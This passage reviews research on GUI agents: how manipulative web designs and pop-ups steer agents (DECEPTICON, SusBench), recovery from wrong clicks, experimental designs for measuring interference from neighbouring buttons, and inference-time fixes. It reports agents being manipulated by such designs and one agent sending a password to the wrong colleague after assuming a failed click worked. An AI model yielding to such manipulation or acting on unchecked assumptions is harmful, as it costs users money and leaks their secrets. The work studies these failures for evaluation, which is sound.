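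Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found much greater susceptibility. They generated 600 web tasks with manipulative designs and made a matching page without the design for each. Every agent tried each task ten times. All the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on the matching pages, but between 19.6% and 36.5% with the designs present, compared with 81.0% for people. The designs achieved their purpose 31.0% of the time against people, 59.6% against the most resistant agent, which used OpenAI's o3, and 78.5% against GPT-4o.

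The paired pages differed only in the design, so the design must have caused the drop in completed tasks. The zero manipulation rate on the control pages is weaker evidence, because an agent can't accept a preselected extra that has been removed. The designs manipulated agents between 55.0% and 71.4% of the time on 100 tasks from real websites, which had no control version.

The results of SusBench and DECEPTICON differ most on false signs of popularity. Agents usually avoided them in SusBench but fell for them between 60% and 94% of the time in DECEPTICON. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. In the SusBench example, a claim about popularity promoted a free trial that nobody had requested, so the agent could decline it. In DECEPTICON, an agent might be told to buy a bouquet for less than $30 and have to choose among several. A label about what other customers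 bought can influence that choice without appearing to conflict with the instruction.

Cuvin and colleagues also report that manipulation is more effective on larger models and with longer reasoning, but their main comparison gives this little support. The designs manipulated GPT-5 less often than GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5%), and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly equal.

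### What happens after a wrong click

One shopping task in RealGUINoise was to search for a white dress. On the clean page, the agent typed the words, pressed the search button and reported a result. On the noisy page, it first clicked a deceptive banner, which took it to the hijacked page. It then opened that page's source code, searched it for "white dress" and then "dress", gave up and returned to the original tab. There it used the search box correctly but ran out of steps before reporting anything.

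Recovery matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose each step has a probability $e$ of a wrong click and the agent corrects a wrong click with probability $r$. If steps are independent and corrections cost nothing, the probability of completing $n$ steps is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - r)\bigr)^n.$$

With a 2% error rate per step, an agent that never recovers from errors completes a 20-step task 67% of the time, while one that corrects four in five errors succeeds 92% of the time. The second figure assumes that making a correction doesn't itself lower the chance of success. That assumption fails in the white dress example, and each correction lowers the chance further when the step limit is tight.

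To correct a wrong click, an agent first has to notice it. *MIRAGE-Bench* describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed and the screen did not change. The agent assumed that the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The first error was harmless, and the agent could have caught it by checking the name at the top of the conversation. In a set of frozen situations where an earlier action had not had the expected effect, models acted on false information between 21% and 56% of the time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues selected these situations because they tend to cause such errors, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

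An agent's record of its own actions can make this worse. In one D-GARA task, GPT-4o typed a book's title into a shopping app's search box just before the app crashed. When it reopened the app and returned to the search page, the box contained a suggestion from the shop. GPT-4o mistook the suggestion for its own earlier input and pressed the search button without retyping the title. According to Chen and colleagues, it relied on its history, which recorded that it had already entered the title, rather than on what was on the screen.

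Some evidence also suggests that agents can recover from distraction. In RealGUINoise, Self-Operating Computer had the highest success rate under noise, and its paths differed most from the clean runs, with an average action difference rate of 1.34. AppAgent had the lowest success rate and the lowest difference rate, 0.79. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept looking again and revising its actions, while AppAgent may have given up early. The two also differ in platform and in how they choose what to click, so the comparison can't establish that persistence caused the higher success rate. None of these benchmarks seems to report the share of distracted clicks that an agent later corrects, which would measure recovery more directly.

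## How to measure interference from neighbouring elements

In the flanker task, a person who sees SSSHSSS answers by moving a lever. The flankers can prompt the wrong movement, but the person cannot select a flanker, because screen positions are not possible answers. Wang, Li and colleagues kept this arrangement when they tested VLMs. A GUI agent, however, answers with a screen position, so it can select any neighbouring element instead of the target.

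Clicks on a target and its neighbours cannot provide a congruency effect in the psychologists' sense, because even two buttons with the same label require different clicks, so no neighbour ever agrees with the target. A click can also land on a neighbour because the model aimed at the target and missed by a few pixels. This error can't occur in the flanker task, since a person can't overshoot a leftward movement and end up moving the lever right. A good design therefore needs one test in which the neighbour is a possible answer and another in which it isn't.

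### A pointing test and a state test

In the pointing test, the model sees the invoice page and has to click "Review details". One version of the page has no other element near that button. The other versions each add one flanker, such as "Pay now", at a set distance, while the target and the rest of the page stay the same. The experimenter records the coordinates of each click and whether it hits the target.

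The state test follows the same logic as the original task. The page has an "Approved" checkbox between two others, "Received" and "Archived". The model has to click "Pay now" if "Approved" is ticked and "Review details" if it is not. Both buttons are far from the checkboxes. The neighbouring checkboxes are congruent if they are in the same state as "Approved" and incongruent if they are in the opposite state. Incongruent neighbours can prompt the wrong response, but the neighbours themselves are never response options. Half of the pages should reverse the rule so that a general preference for "Pay now" is not mistaken for an effect of the ticks.

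A wrong click in the state test could mean that the model misread the checkbox, or that it read the checkbox correctly but chose the wrong button. To find out which, the experimenter can ask the model in a separate call whether "Approved" is ticked. The call is separate because a model that answered the question and clicked in the same call could base its click on the answer it had just written.

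Some pages should have neutral neighbours, such as square information icons of the same size, which have no ticked state. Suppose crowding makes a model mix up the boxes on 20% of pages, so that it reports a neighbour's state. It scores 100% with congruent neighbours and 80% with incongruent ones. A model that identifies every box correctly but gives the competing response on 20% of incongruent pages gets the same two scores. With neutral neighbours, the second model scores 100%. The first has no neighbouring state to report, and if it guesses on the affected 20% of pages, it scores 90%.

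### The measures

Let $A_0$ be click accuracy on isolated targets and $A(d)$ accuracy on the same pages with a flanker at distance $d$. The interference at that distance is

$$I(d) = A_0 - A(d).$$

A negative value means that the flanker helped. If $p_i(d)$ is the click on page $i$ and $F_i(d)$ is the flanker's box, the intrusion rate is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,p_i(d) \in F_i(d)\,].$$

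In the state test, with $A_{\text{con}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ as accuracy with congruent and incongruent neighbours, the congruency effect is

$$C(d) = A_{\text{con}}(d) - A_{\text{inc}}(d).$$

Interference can exceed intrusion, because a flanker may disturb the model without attracting its click. A more sensitive measure uses the coordinates of all clicks, including hits, to calculate their average shift towards the flanker compared with the isolated page.

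Click accuracy also counts a click as an error if it misses the target's box but still has the intended result, and such clicks can be common. *Right Click, Wrong Box* tested this by executing the clicks of three grounding models on two live web applications. About a fifth of the misses on one application and a third on the other had the same effect as clicking the target. More runs don't remove this error, because scoring by the box always undercounts successful clicks. Much of the undercount would cancel in a comparison of the same page with and without a flanker. It would not cancel if the flanker triggered the same action as the target, so each flanker has to do something different.

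### Distance, similarity and conflict

The experiment should vary the gap in small steps and plot interference against it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that machine vision researchers have begun to borrow such curves from psychophysics, the study of how perception changes with measurable properties of a stimulus. Six gaps from 4 to 128 pixels, each double the last, would cover most toolbars and forms.

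At each gap, the flanker should vary in appearance and in how well it fits the instruction. It can have the target's colour and shape or different ones. Its label can be close in meaning to "Review details", such as "Inspect charge", or unrelated, such as "Print document". All three labels have 14 characters, so the amount of text stays the same. "Review payment" would be a worse competing label because it resembles the target in appearance as well as meaning.

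Crossing the factors in this way gives 24 combinations, and *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) shows one way to generate them. It used a program to draw chess and poker scenes in every combination of the properties under study, often with five or ten images per combination, and held everything else constant. On a sample of 80 images, answers to real and generated scenes correlated above 0.9 for six of eight models. Generated web pages might be even closer to real ones, since a browser draws both. But the models in GUI-Primitives did far better on generated screenshots than on real ones, so part of the experiment should use real pages.

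Distance can be measured in pixels, target widths or visual tokens. The 16-pixel gap between the two invoice buttons is a tenth of the target's width, or half a token in a model with 32-pixel tokens. To separate these scales, the experimenter can double the buttons' width and keep the gap at 16 pixels, which halves the distance in target widths only. Shifting the whole page by 8 or 16 pixels changes which parts of the buttons share a token but keeps the gap the same in pixels and target widths. If interference changes with these shifts, token boundaries probably contribute to it. If it changes with the gap relative to the buttons' width, the cause is more likely how the model locates whole elements.

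### Controls

An extra element anywhere on the page might lower accuracy, so each of the four kinds of flanker should also appear far from the target, for example 800 pixels away. If $A_{\text{far}}$ is accuracy on those pages, $A_{\text{far}} - A(d)$ measures the additional loss in accuracy caused by proximity. Including the isolated version, each page then has 29 versions. Collecting four answers to every version of 1,000 pages would give 116,000 answers per model. This is realistic, because Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, collected 115,200 from each of two Claude models both with and without extended reasoning.

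Models may also prefer one side of the screen. Jahin and Parvez found that clicks landed on one of the two candidate elements 2.7 times as often when the target was on the left. Flankers should therefore appear equally often on each side, and each button should be the target on half of the pages. Watanabe applied a similar reversal to a set of 25 optical illusions, redrawing the two-sided ones to favour the other side. A model that always prefers one side then follows the illusion in half of the answers where it names a side. Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended reasoning scored 54% to 55% on this measure, so its many illusion answers were weak evidence that it perceived the illusions.

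Watanabe also removed the parts of each picture that cause the illusion. For three of the figures, the models still gave the illusion answer in 94% to 100% of calls, apparently because they recognised the figure. A model might also recognise a row such as HHSHH as a psychology test and answer from what it has read about such tests. Testing on newly generated interface pages reduces that risk.

Flankers, including their shadows and outlines, should never cover any part of the target. Otherwise the measurement would mix interference with the large effect of occlusion that Zhao and colleagues found.

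The instructions need to be unambiguous to people, especially when the flanker's label is close in meaning to the target's. Five annotators checked 196 of Jahin and Parvez's questions and rejected 11. They agreed with the intended answer on 96.9% of the rest, but they chose between two marked boxes, while the models had to find the target on an unmarked screen. A fairer check would have people click on the same unmarked screens. Wang, Li and colleagues had a second reviewer answer each question without seeing the first reviewer's label, which is a useful safeguard.

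The image has to reach the model at a known size. In tests from May 2026, Jahin and Parvez found that Anthropic's system shrank large images to at most 1,568 pixels on the long side and OpenAI's to about 1,024. On a page 1,920 pixels wide, OpenAI's limit would reduce a 16-pixel gap to less than 9 pixels. Jahin and Parvez dealt with the resizing by shrinking the images to at most 1,500 pixels themselves and converting the coordinates back. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes an eye-chart test that used the companies' consumer apps, where such processing is hidden. The researchers also did not record the exact model version in every session, so some of the differences they found may be due to version changes.

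A model can sometimes guess where a button will be without using the screenshot. When Jahin and Parvez replaced the screenshots with blank images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was still correct 6.5% of the time, down from 22.0%. The pointing test should therefore vary the target's position between pages and include a run with blank images.

### Repeated answers

The same model can give different answers to the same page, so a single answer may be unrepresentative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. More repetition can reduce the variance by at most two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

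Comparing conditions on the same pages can also make smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores would normally need to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang compares different models, but the same logic applies to one model on two versions of a page.

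Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model nearly always give its most likely answer. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. A page that the model gets right 60% of the time would become one it always gets right, and a page it gets right 40% of the time would become one it always gets wrong. A flanker's small effect could then disappear on most pages and look very large on a few. If the agent normally runs at temperature zero, the experimenter should test it at that setting and vary the pages slightly instead of repeating them.

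### What aiming error alone would produce

A model that ignores the flanker completely will still click on it occasionally if the two buttons are close enough. A null model estimates how often this should happen. Let $c_i$ be the centre of target $i$ and $p_i$ the click on the isolated page. The errors $p_i - c_i$ have an average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected intrusion rate is the part of that curve that lies over the flanker's box:

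$$R_{\text{null}}(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_{F_i(d)} \mathcal{N}(p;\, c_i + \mu,\, \Sigma)\, dp.$$

If icons are 16 pixels wide and high, and clicks are centred on the target with a standard deviation of 6 pixels in each direction, about 67% of the clicks hit the target. If another icon touches the target's right edge, 7.5% of the clicks land on it. With a gap of 8 pixels that share falls to 0.3%, and with 16 pixels it is almost zero.

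In the pointing test, aiming error alone produces a nonzero intrusion rate but no interference. Adding an icon changes what the stray clicks hit but not where they go, so accuracy stays at 67% at every gap. Aiming error is a more demanding baseline than the random clicks Zhang and colleagues used, because it reflects how the particular model misses.

The spread has to be measured across many different isolated targets, because repeated answers to one page may be almost identical, as *GUI-Actor* reports, even if they all miss by the same ten pixels. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy in other tasks too. In the eye-chart test, every model passed a check for internal consistency, but their accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. The spread of repeated answers still carries some information, and *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) treats it as a sign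 of the model's confidence.

It is an assumption that click errors follow a bell curve. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to set confidence targets for clicks at different distances from an element's centre, but that use does not show that real errors have this shape. Models also make some large misses that would be almost impossible under a bell curve fitted to small errors. A simple check is to count how many clicks on the isolated pages land where the flanker will later appear. With four answers to each of 1,000 pages, this count can detect rates well below 1%.

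If intrusions exceed the null model's prediction, the next step is to estimate how many clicks the model aimed at the flanker. Let $\lambda$ be that share, $\gamma$ the share of wild misses, $u$ their distribution over the screen, and $c_T$ and $c_F$ the centres of the target and the flanker. The distribution of clicks is then

$$f(p) = (1 - \lambda - \gamma)\, \mathcal{N}(p;\, c_T + \mu,\, \Sigma) + \lambda\, \mathcal{N}(p;\, c_F + \mu,\, \Sigma) + \gamma\, u(p).$$

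Researchers have used models of this type to study crowding in people. In *Mixture model investigation of the inner–outer asymmetry in visual crowding*, a model without mistaken reports of flankers described people's errors well when there were no flankers. With four flankers, a model that included such reports fitted better. With two, interference was small and neither model fitted clearly better.

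A high value of $\lambda$ does not prove that the model chose the flanker. *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* warns that such methods count every response that substitution could explain as a substitution. Applied to data derived from a pooling model, they attributed up to 72% of responses to substitution in one analysis and up to 84% in another. Some clicks that seem aimed at a flanker could likewise come from a blend of the two positions, particularly at small gaps. Intrusions at wide gaps are easier to interpret because a blend would land between the buttons.

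### A worked comparison of 1,000 screens

Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 1,000 screens with flankers and one to each without them, with these results:

| | Right with flankers | Wrong with flankers |
|---|---|---|
| Right without flankers | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong without flankers | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, so the interference is 3 percentage points. Only the screens on which the outcome changed contribute to this difference. With $b = 60$ screens that fail only with flankers, $c = 30$ that fail only without them and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is

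$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b + c) - (b - c)^2 / n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{90 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.0094.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 1.1 to 4.9 points. If the two conditions had used different screens, the same accuracies would have given an interval from 0.2 to 5.8 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses the paired formula to compare language models before and after further training. Its paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

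McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 60 to 30 would be if flankers were equally likely to change the outcome in either direction:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 3.16, \qquad \chi^2 = z^2 = 10.$$

The probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.0016, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. They recommend either the version above or the "mid-p" version, which gives a p-value of about 0.0015 here. They advise against the exact conditional test and the continuity correction because both miss too many real effects. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses these two versions, the exact test when fewer than 25 outcomes changed and the continuity correction otherwise.

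Whether to apply the continuity correction could matter in the full experiment, which has 24 combinations of gap, appearance and label. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if flankers had no effect. Jahin and Parvez therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the strongest of the 24 results to have a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. The split of 60 to 30 meets this threshold without the continuity correction (p = 0.0016) but not with it (p = 0.0022).

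The net difference of 30 is a better estimate of how many screens the flankers disrupted than the 60 new failures (6% of the screens). As with the interrupted Android tasks, some of the new failures may reflect chance differences between runs.

The calculation also treats the screens as independent. If they came from only 50 applications, the agent's results on screens from the same application would tend to be similar. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large. An increase of that size would widen the interval to roughly −2.6 to 8.6 points, and the experiment would be inconclusive.

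According to Miller's sample-size formula, a test needs about 780 independent screens for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect when 9% of outcomes change. Under the same conditions, it needs about 7,000 to detect a one-point effect.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table sets out the pattern that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Pointing test | State test |
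|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Accuracy falls at small gaps, even with unrelated labels, and more when the flanker looks like the target. Some clicks land between the two. | The model misreads the checkbox when neighbours are close, including neutral ones. |
| Response competition | Accuracy falls mainly when the flanker's label fits the instruction, and still falls at wide gaps. Intrusions exceed the null model's prediction. | Incongruent neighbours cause wrong clicks and neutral ones do not. The model can often read the checkbox correctly in a separate call. |
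| Aiming error | Accuracy stays the same. Intrusions occur only at small gaps, at the rate that the null model predicts. | The neighbours' states make no difference. |
| No effect | Accuracy, intrusions and the average position of the clicks all match the isolated pages. | Accuracy is the same with congruent, incongruent, neutral and no neighbours. |

Crowding might also widen the scatter of clicks around the target, since human crowding involves greater uncertainty about position. The null model would then underestimate intrusions at small gaps even if the agent always aimed at the correct button. The mixture model can allow for this if its $\Sigma$ is free to change when a flanker is present.

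Reading errors can also help identify crowding. *Visual crowding is a combination of an increase of positional uncertainty* describes an experiment by Põder and Wagemans in which people often reported a whole flanker in place of the target, or gave the target some of the flanker's features. Evaluators could ask a VLM to report the label and colour of a chosen button. If it answered that "Review details" is green when only "Pay now" is green, it would have combined features from the two buttons.

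The crossed design can show when crowding and response competition occur together. A model might lose four points when any flanker is within 8 pixels, and another six when the flanker has a plausible label, whatever the gap. This would be a reason to look for separate remedies, because enlarging the screenshot might recover the four points but leave most of the six.

Evidence that neighbouring elements have no effect must include a narrow confidence interval around zero, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. If results changed in one direction on 30 of 1,000 screens and in the other direction on another 30, the estimate would be zero, but the interval would run from −1.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 2,300 screens. Even a one-point effect could matter when an agent clicks hundreds of times a day beside buttons like "Pay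 now".

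## Reducing interference at inference time

Developers can make an agent's clicks more accurate without changing the model's weights, usually by running the model several times before the agent acts. The extra runs take time, but only the final click affects the screen. How much they reduce interference depends on the input to each run. For example, a crop around "Review details" and "Pay now" enlarges both buttons and removes the rest of the page, but the model can still confuse the two.

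### Zooming in

*Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ZoomClick. The model first locates the target on the whole screenshot, then separately on each quarter of it. If one of the quarter-screen answers is close enough to the whole-screen answer, ZoomClick starts from that point. Otherwise it starts from the whole-screen answer. It crops the screenshot to half its width and height around the starting point and runs the model again, then makes a smaller crop around the new answer and runs the model once more to get the final click position. ZoomClick plans no crop smaller than 768 pixels on a side, so that some context remains. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the two crops measure 1920 by 1080 and 960 by 768.

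ZoomClick raised the accuracy of UI-Venus-7B, a model built for interfaces, from 50.3% to 65.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and that of Qwen3-VL-32B from 54.0% to 72.1%. On UI-Vision, UI-Venus-7B gained 8.9 points and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 2.6.

A crop in the wrong place excludes the target. Suppose the invoice page is 1920 pixels wide and also has a "Payment details" link at pixel 200, and the model's first answer lands on that link. The first crop then reaches pixel 960 at most. The "Review details" button begins at pixel 1200, so every element the model can choose from is wrong. The next crop could include part of the button again, but only if the model's second answer fell near the right edge of the first crop.

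The quarter-screen answers do little to correct a first answer that lands on an element far from the target. Jiang and colleagues let a quarter-screen answer replace the whole-screen one only if the two are within 50 pixels of each other, so the replacement can't move the starting point far enough to fix such an error.

Zooming can also lose a target that the model has already found. Jiang and colleagues ran UI-Venus-72B through four zoom steps on ScreenSpot-Pro and grouped the items by the steps at which it was correct. The reported percentages imply that it found and then lost the target on about 79 items, or 5% of the benchmark. They attribute these losses to missing context and to distractors that become more prominent in a narrow view. However, most other models became more accurate on the same items as they zoomed. In the harder group, of about 37 items, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 21.6%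 to 54.1%. The losses may therefore reflect chance and the weaknesses of one model more than anything about the screens. In some failures, though, the model did choose a similar item close to the target, such as when it was told to unpin the first email or view the oldest logs.

*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) zooms only when the model's answers suggest that it is unsure. The model first generates eight boxes from the whole screenshot, with enough randomness that they vary. The method then adds the average overlap between the boxes to the model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote. If this score is high, the method returns the box supported by the most other boxes. If the score is low, it discards the two boxes farthest from the middle of the group, crops the screenshot around the other six and runs the model once more on the crop.

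The size of the crop depends on how much the six boxes disagree. In each direction, let $\operatorname{Var}(z)$ be the variance of the boxes' centres and $w$ the size of a box. With the settings for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the side of the square crop is

$$\max(5\sigma_x,\ 5\sigma_y,\ 512), \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(z) + \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{w^2}{16}\right).$$

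Suppose three boxes cover "Review details" and three cover "Pay now". The buttons' centres are 176 pixels apart and each button is 160 pixels wide, so $\sigma_x = \sqrt{88^2 + 40^2} \approx 97$. Five times this is 483 pixels, which is below the minimum crop width, so the crop is 512 pixels wide. It runs from pixel 1112 to pixel 1624 and contains both buttons, so the model sees them enlarged but must still choose between them. If all eight boxes had covered "Pay now", the score would have been high and the method would have returned "Pay now" without zooming.

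UI-Zoomer raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%. When the model answered eight times without zooming, at least one answer was right on only 58.2% of the items, so zooming must have helped it find some targets that all eight answers missed. Adjusting the crop to how much the answers disagreed made little difference, since a fixed crop of 30% reached 61.35%. Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and crop size for each combination of model and benchmark, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new software.

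UI-Zoomer zooms selectively because zooming can do harm on easy screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, which has ordinary screenshots with larger targets, an earlier method that always zooms reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2% and increased the running time from 36 minutes to almost seven hours. UI-Zoomer also did worse than no zooming there when its threshold sent nearly every item to the cropping step. Its remaining failures often involve several similar icons in a dense layout, where flankers are most likely to interfere.

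### Voting across several views

Small changes to a screenshot can move a click a long way. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MVP*, added a 28-pixel border to the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots and compared GTA1-7B's clicks with and without it. The clicks moved by 193 pixels on average, going from correct to wrong on 7.3% of the items and from wrong to correct on 7.8%. A border contains nothing to click, so researchers who add a flanker to a screenshot could easily mistake this instability for interference.

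Multi-View Prediction (MVP) collects answers from several views of a screenshot and takes a vote. The model first answers on the whole screenshot, and MVP records the 100 visual tokens that receive the most attention when the model writes the comma between the two coordinates. MVP considers a region of 1280 by 720 pixels around each token, keeps the four regions that contain the most of these tokens, and doubles their size. The model then answers on each region. MVP groups answers that lie within about 14 pixels of a common centre and clicks the middle of the largest group.

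About 83% of the selected regions contained the target. A bad crop is less harmful here than in ZoomClick because it affects only one of the five votes and does not determine the model's next input.

GTA1-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 49.8% to 61.7%. Voting over versions of the screenshot that differed only in their borders reached 57.3%, so more than half of the gain can come from reducing the effect of unstable predictions, without removing distractors or enlarging anything. Averaging the predicted coordinates instead of voting lowered accuracy to 46.6%, presumably because the average of two competing elements' positions often lies on neither.

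Voting across views works if the right answers agree and the wrong ones scatter. Suppose the model answers from five independent views and has a 40% chance of finding the target in each. If the wrong answers all land in different places, two correct answers are enough to win, which happens 66% of the time. If they all land on the same distractor, the target needs three votes and wins only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% accuracy of a single answer.

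Real errors lie between these extremes. Zhang, Pan and colleagues assume that wrong answers scatter, but they also observe that answers from different views tend to gather around a few fixed positions. When the number of views increased from four to ten, the share of items with at least one right answer rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, but the share on which the vote chose a right answer fell from 61.7% to 60.6%.

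### Comparing candidates

*BAMI* combines zooming with an explicit comparison between elements. The paper first investigates why TianXi-Action-7B, a small grounding model, misses targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. It runs the model 300 times on a screenshot, with random parts covered each time, which takes about 20 minutes per screenshot. A heatmap of the answers shows the places the model tends to choose when part of the image is covered.

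They applied this to 50 errors and sorted them into four groups. In 27 cases (54%), similar regions or misleading meanings had distracted the model. They call this ambiguity bias. In 10 (20%), the model had identified the target but clicked to one side of it. They call this precision bias and attribute it to high resolution. In 7 (14%), the model had not recognised the target at all. The other 6 fitted none of these descriptions.

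With only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to ambiguity runs from about 40% to 68%. The heatmaps also combine all 300 runs, regardless of which part of the screen was covered. Comparing the runs by covered area would give stronger evidence. If the clicks moved to "Review details" when "Pay now" was covered, but didn't move when an equal amount of another area was covered, then "Pay now" must have drawn the clicks.

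The developers attribute ambiguity bias to how models write coordinates. If the right value is 789, then 189 has one wrong digit and 801 has three, although 189 is 600 units away and 801 only 12. Training penalises wrong digits, so it does little to favour 801. This could explain why some misses are so large, but it doesn't explain well why models confuse similar elements, because a wrong first digit would send the click to an arbitrary place.

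BAMI itself works in two rounds. For the invoice, a round might go as follows:

1. The model answers with a box around "Pay now".
2. The method covers that box and runs the model again, so that it has to choose something else, such as "Review details".
3. A second model, the selector, receives both boxes and the instruction and chooses one.
4. The method crops the screenshot around the chosen box, keeping 50% to 70% of it, and the next round begins.

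A round can include a third candidate. The click goes to the centre of the box chosen in the final round. The selector is prompted to consider what each element does, compare the screen with familiar patterns and prefer interactive elements to plain text. This preference should help it choose between a heading and a button, but not between two buttons.

TianXi-Action-7B's score rose from 51.9% to 57.8% with GPT-5 as the selector. Zooming alone raised it to 55.2%, and candidate selection alone raised it to 54.3%. These separate gains of 3.3 and 2.4 points add up to almost the full 5.9-point gain, so the two steps seem to correct mostly different errors.

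Selection's gain is small compared with the number of errors it is meant to fix. TianXi-Action-7B missed about 760 of the benchmark's 1,581 targets. If the 50 errors were representative, ambiguity caused about 410 of these misses, but selection alone corrected a net 38. By the same estimate, imprecision caused about 150, and zooming alone corrected a net 52.

The benefit also depends on the selector. With the weakest selector tested, the full method scored 55.3%, almost exactly the same as zooming alone. GPT-5 was the best selector, but it adds its own knowledge of software, so the result does not show that the small model could have resolved the ambiguity itself. A Qwen3-VL-8B selector that the developers trained for this task reached 56.2%. That version is no longer training-free, although it leaves the grounding model's weights unchanged.

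### Removing parts of the input

A method can discard some of a screenshot's visual tokens instead of cropping it. *FocusUI* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that scores each part of the image by how well it matches the instruction, and the model then processes only the highest-scoring parts. A marker replaces each run of discarded tokens, which helps the model keep track of where the remaining ones belong. In a smaller version of the experiment, with half of the tokens discarded, accuracy was 42.3% with markers and 29.2% without them.

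FocusUI is only partly an inference-time remedy because it involves training the scoring network and then fine-tuning all of the model's weights. Once trained, it runs once per click, and the user can choose how many tokens to keep. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro with all of its tokens, 46.5% with half of them and 45.1% with 30%. At 30%, it ran 1.44 times as fast and used 17% less memory.

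Removing most of the screen usually lowered accuracy slightly, although a 2-billion-parameter version gained 0.6 points with half of its tokens. If distant clutter caused many errors, accuracy should have risen. It fell partly because the selection sometimes discards the target. The top half of the image by score contained 97% of the target area, but the top quarter contained only 84%. The network also scores parts of the image by how well they match the instruction, so it would probably keep a plausible competitor such as "Review and pay" while discarding unrelated links that did little harm.

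Methods that discard tokens without retraining did much worse. Ouyang and colleagues tested three of them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and even the best one lowered accuracy from 26.1% to 21.0% when it kept half of the tokens.

In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also remove parts of the screen, but only during training, when they cover a random rectangle in some of the screenshots. The trained agent receives the full current screenshot, so its improvement comes from its new weights. To save computing power, it drops the visual tokens of earlier screenshots partway through the network.

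In a pilot experiment, cropping each phone screen to the half that contained the correct click raised the share of correct steps from 66.0% to 68.8%. This suggests that removing unrelated elements helps a little. But the cropping used the position of the correct click, which a real agent doesn't have, and it also narrowed down where the click could be.

The main results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer distractors caused the improvement. Covering random rectangles of the screenshots during training raised the share of correct steps on the same benchmark from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain was smaller when Chen, Zhou and colleagues placed the rectangles mostly away from the correct click. Those rectangles should hide more of the unrelated elements and less of the target, so they should have helped more if removing distractors caused the gain. Random covering may help mainly by making the training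 examples more varied.

### Numbered marks and lists of elements

Numbered marks, as in Set-of-Mark, keep an agent from pressing the wrong button because its click was a few pixels off, but the model still has to choose the right number. The marks greatly helped GPT-5 on GUI-Primitives, where one of the two marks was always correct. In ordinary use, a target that the element detector misses gets no mark.

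Marks on a model's own candidate answers have had mixed results. In one version of ZoomClick, Qwen3-VL-32B was shown the whole-screen answer and the four quarter-screen answers as numbered red dots and chose the starting point. Its accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 72.1% using the simple distance rule and 68.9% without this step. The dots may have covered some of the tiny targets.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues also replaced MVP's vote with a 4-billion-parameter model that chose among numbered dots. On GTA1-7B's answers, this selector scored 60.5% before special training and 62.8% afterwards, compared with 61.7% for the vote. On Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, even the trained selector did no better than voting. The wrong dots in its training examples were placed at random, so the training included few plausible distractors.

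An accessibility tree goes further than marks by replacing the picture of each element with text. This rules out errors from visual crowding and poor aim, but the agent can still choose the wrong label, and a pop-up's offer appears in the list like any other option.

The available evidence fits this distinction. In Ma and colleagues' test with pop-ups, giving agents a list of possible actions helped SeeClick but made GPT-4o far more likely to follow the pop-up. Dialogs also disrupted the Android agents that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested, even though those agents took their coordinates from the app's layout.

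BAMI tested adding a text description of the interface to the screenshot, listing each element's position and text. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and some new errors appeared. But a VLM wrote the description, so it may have contained mistakes that a real accessibility tree would not. Longer or clearer instructions have not reliably helped either. In BAMI's experiments, expanding the user's request did no better than adding the text description, and the prompt tested on the Idis photographs helped little.

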